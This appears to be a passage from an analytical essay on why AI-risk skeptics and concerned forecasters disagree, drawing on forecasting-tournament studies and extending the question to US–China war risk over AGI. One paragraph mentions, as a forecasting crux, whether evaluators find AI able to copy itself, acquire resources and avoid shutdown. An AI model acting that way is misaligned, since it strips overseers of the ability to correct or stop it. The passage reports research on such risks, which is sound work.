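The gap shrank by about five percentage points, nearly all because the concerned group lowered its estimates. Even that change may not have been due to the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

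Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The groups had similar views on whether very capable AI would arrive this century, but differed on how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to deeper assumptions. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the example of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

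The groups also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. Two sides can expect a crux to narrow the gap between their estimates only if they predict different answers to it. In an invented example, one person puts the risk of a catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at 1%. The first thinks AI has an 80% chance of passing some dangerous milestone by 2030, and the second thinks it has a 20% chance.

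| Answer in 2030 | First person's new estimate | Second person's new estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the milestone | 24% | 4.2% | 19.8 points |
| AI doesn't pass it | 4% | 0.2% | 3.8 points |

An observer who thought the milestone was as likely to be reached as not would expect the gap to fall from 19 points to 11.8. If both people had given the milestone a 50% chance, the expected gap would have stayed at 19, however much either outcome changed their estimates.

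The best crux in the real study narrowed disagreement far less. It was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5. In the earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about the next few years of AI while disagreeing about extinction, which helps explain why short-term questions narrowed the gap so little.

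One result does support the idea that the two groups work apart. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would see a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. Either way, an argument from outside the group would have less effect than the same argument from a respected colleague.

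### What later work found

A peer-reviewed version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using software to map what well-known optimists and pessimists had said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. The two sides disagreed mostly about causes and predictions, and much less about morality. If that is also true of war risk, evidence should in principle be able to settle more of the dispute than if the two groups had different values.

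Track records have not shown whom to believe about long-term risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Both groups thought it unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, with superforecasters giving it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. People who forecast well in the short term did not tend toward any particular view of existential risk.

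The study's result may not carry over to war between the United States and China. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed strongly, which made the study an unusually hard test. Its skeptics were mostly generalists, and a China specialist might bring facts that are new to an AI-focused analyst. Human extinction has no precedent, but participants in a study of war could examine past crises and, if they forecast only a few years ahead, soon find out who was right. Much of the apparent disagreement about war also comes from estimating different events, and a group could quickly remove that part by agreeing on definitions.

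War risk could be harder to agree on for other reasons. The case for an attack over AGI depends on several theoretical steps, and the skeptics distrusted that kind of argument. A group studying war risk would have to settle facts about Chinese politics as well as AI, and secret information would be relevant to both.

### Joint work

The volume by Kreps and colleagues was meant partly to strengthen ties between communities interested in AI and international security. It brought them together in one book, but the contributors wrote separate papers, which the editors printed largely as submitted. In their introduction, the editors compare the arguments and set out the choices those arguments leave for policymakers, but they do not offer a joint forecast. None of the six contributors is mainly a China specialist, so the volume connects AI policy with the study of war much more than with the study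 of China.

ChinaTalk comes closer to joining the two fields. It published the staged debate about Beijing's interest in AGI and Qian's essay. Wagner and colleagues recommend several of its pieces to AI-focused readers. Some people also work in both fields. Jimmy Goodrich, for example, advises RAND on technology and studies China at the University of California. He spoke on the Hoover Institution's *Digital Flashpoint*, a panel about whether AI would calm or worsen a US–China crisis.

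Unofficial US–China talks, such as those between Brookings and Tsinghua's security center, can correct American guesses about Chinese views, but they don't necessarily bring AI-focused analysts and China specialists together. If each side sends only security experts, the participants may understand one another well and still know little about frontier AI.

Some Chinese engineers already know American arguments about AI. *Topology of "China AI"* is an interview with an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company who reads X every morning and debates on LessWrong. The interviewer thinks that information flows much less systematically from China to America. He is only one engineer, whom a group of American technology writers met on a tour, and can't represent his profession, but the imbalance in student numbers supports the interviewer's view.

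### Whether mixed teams meet in the middle

People who cross from one field to the other don't reliably end up with moderate views. Stokes, an Asia specialist who took up AGI, recommended that Washington rehearse intervening against a Chinese program. Weisiger, who assumed AGI for the sake of argument, remained fairly calm.

A team could combine its members' knowledge by giving each person one step of the problem. With invented numbers, the AI expert might estimate a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, the China specialist a 30% chance that this would alarm Beijing, and the expert on war a 10% chance that an alarmed Beijing would fight. Multiplying these gives 1.5%, which is meaningless as a joint estimate if the AI expert had in mind gradually improving office assistants and the China specialist imagined a sudden American superintelligence. To avoid this, the team would have to discuss each step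 together, which takes much longer than dividing up the steps.

Averaging may improve accuracy even when nobody changes their mind. In the 2022 tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But when two groups disagree, the median depends on how many people the organizers choose from each. If 30 China specialists say 2% and 10 AI-focused analysts say 20%, the median is 2%, and if the group sizes are reversed, it is 20%.

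### How much of the gap silos explain

The separation between the two groups explains their omissions better than it explains their conclusions. An American who can't read Chinese may miss the ambiguity in Beijing's word for AGI, and readers can't learn what Taiwan experts think about AI from a survey that didn't ask them. More contact between the groups would fix such omissions fairly easily.

It would reduce disagreement less among people who already know the arguments. Fearon has read Aschenbrenner and still thinks nuclear weapons would protect the loser of a race to AGI. China specialists also disagree among themselves about whether Beijing wants AGI, even though they read the same documents in the original. If the separation between the two groups were the main cause of disagreement, opinion within each group should be much more uniform than it is.

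Contact between the two groups would help most with disagreements like the one between the hypothetical analysts A and B, who differ over whether both governments will come to see AGI as imminent. A China specialist could tell A a great deal about how Beijing forms its views, and an AI researcher could tell B what Beijing is likely to see in the next few years. A and C agree on that question but differ over how dangerous such a belief would be between two nuclear powers. Speaking fluent Chinese or having access to a frontier laboratory would not give them the answer.
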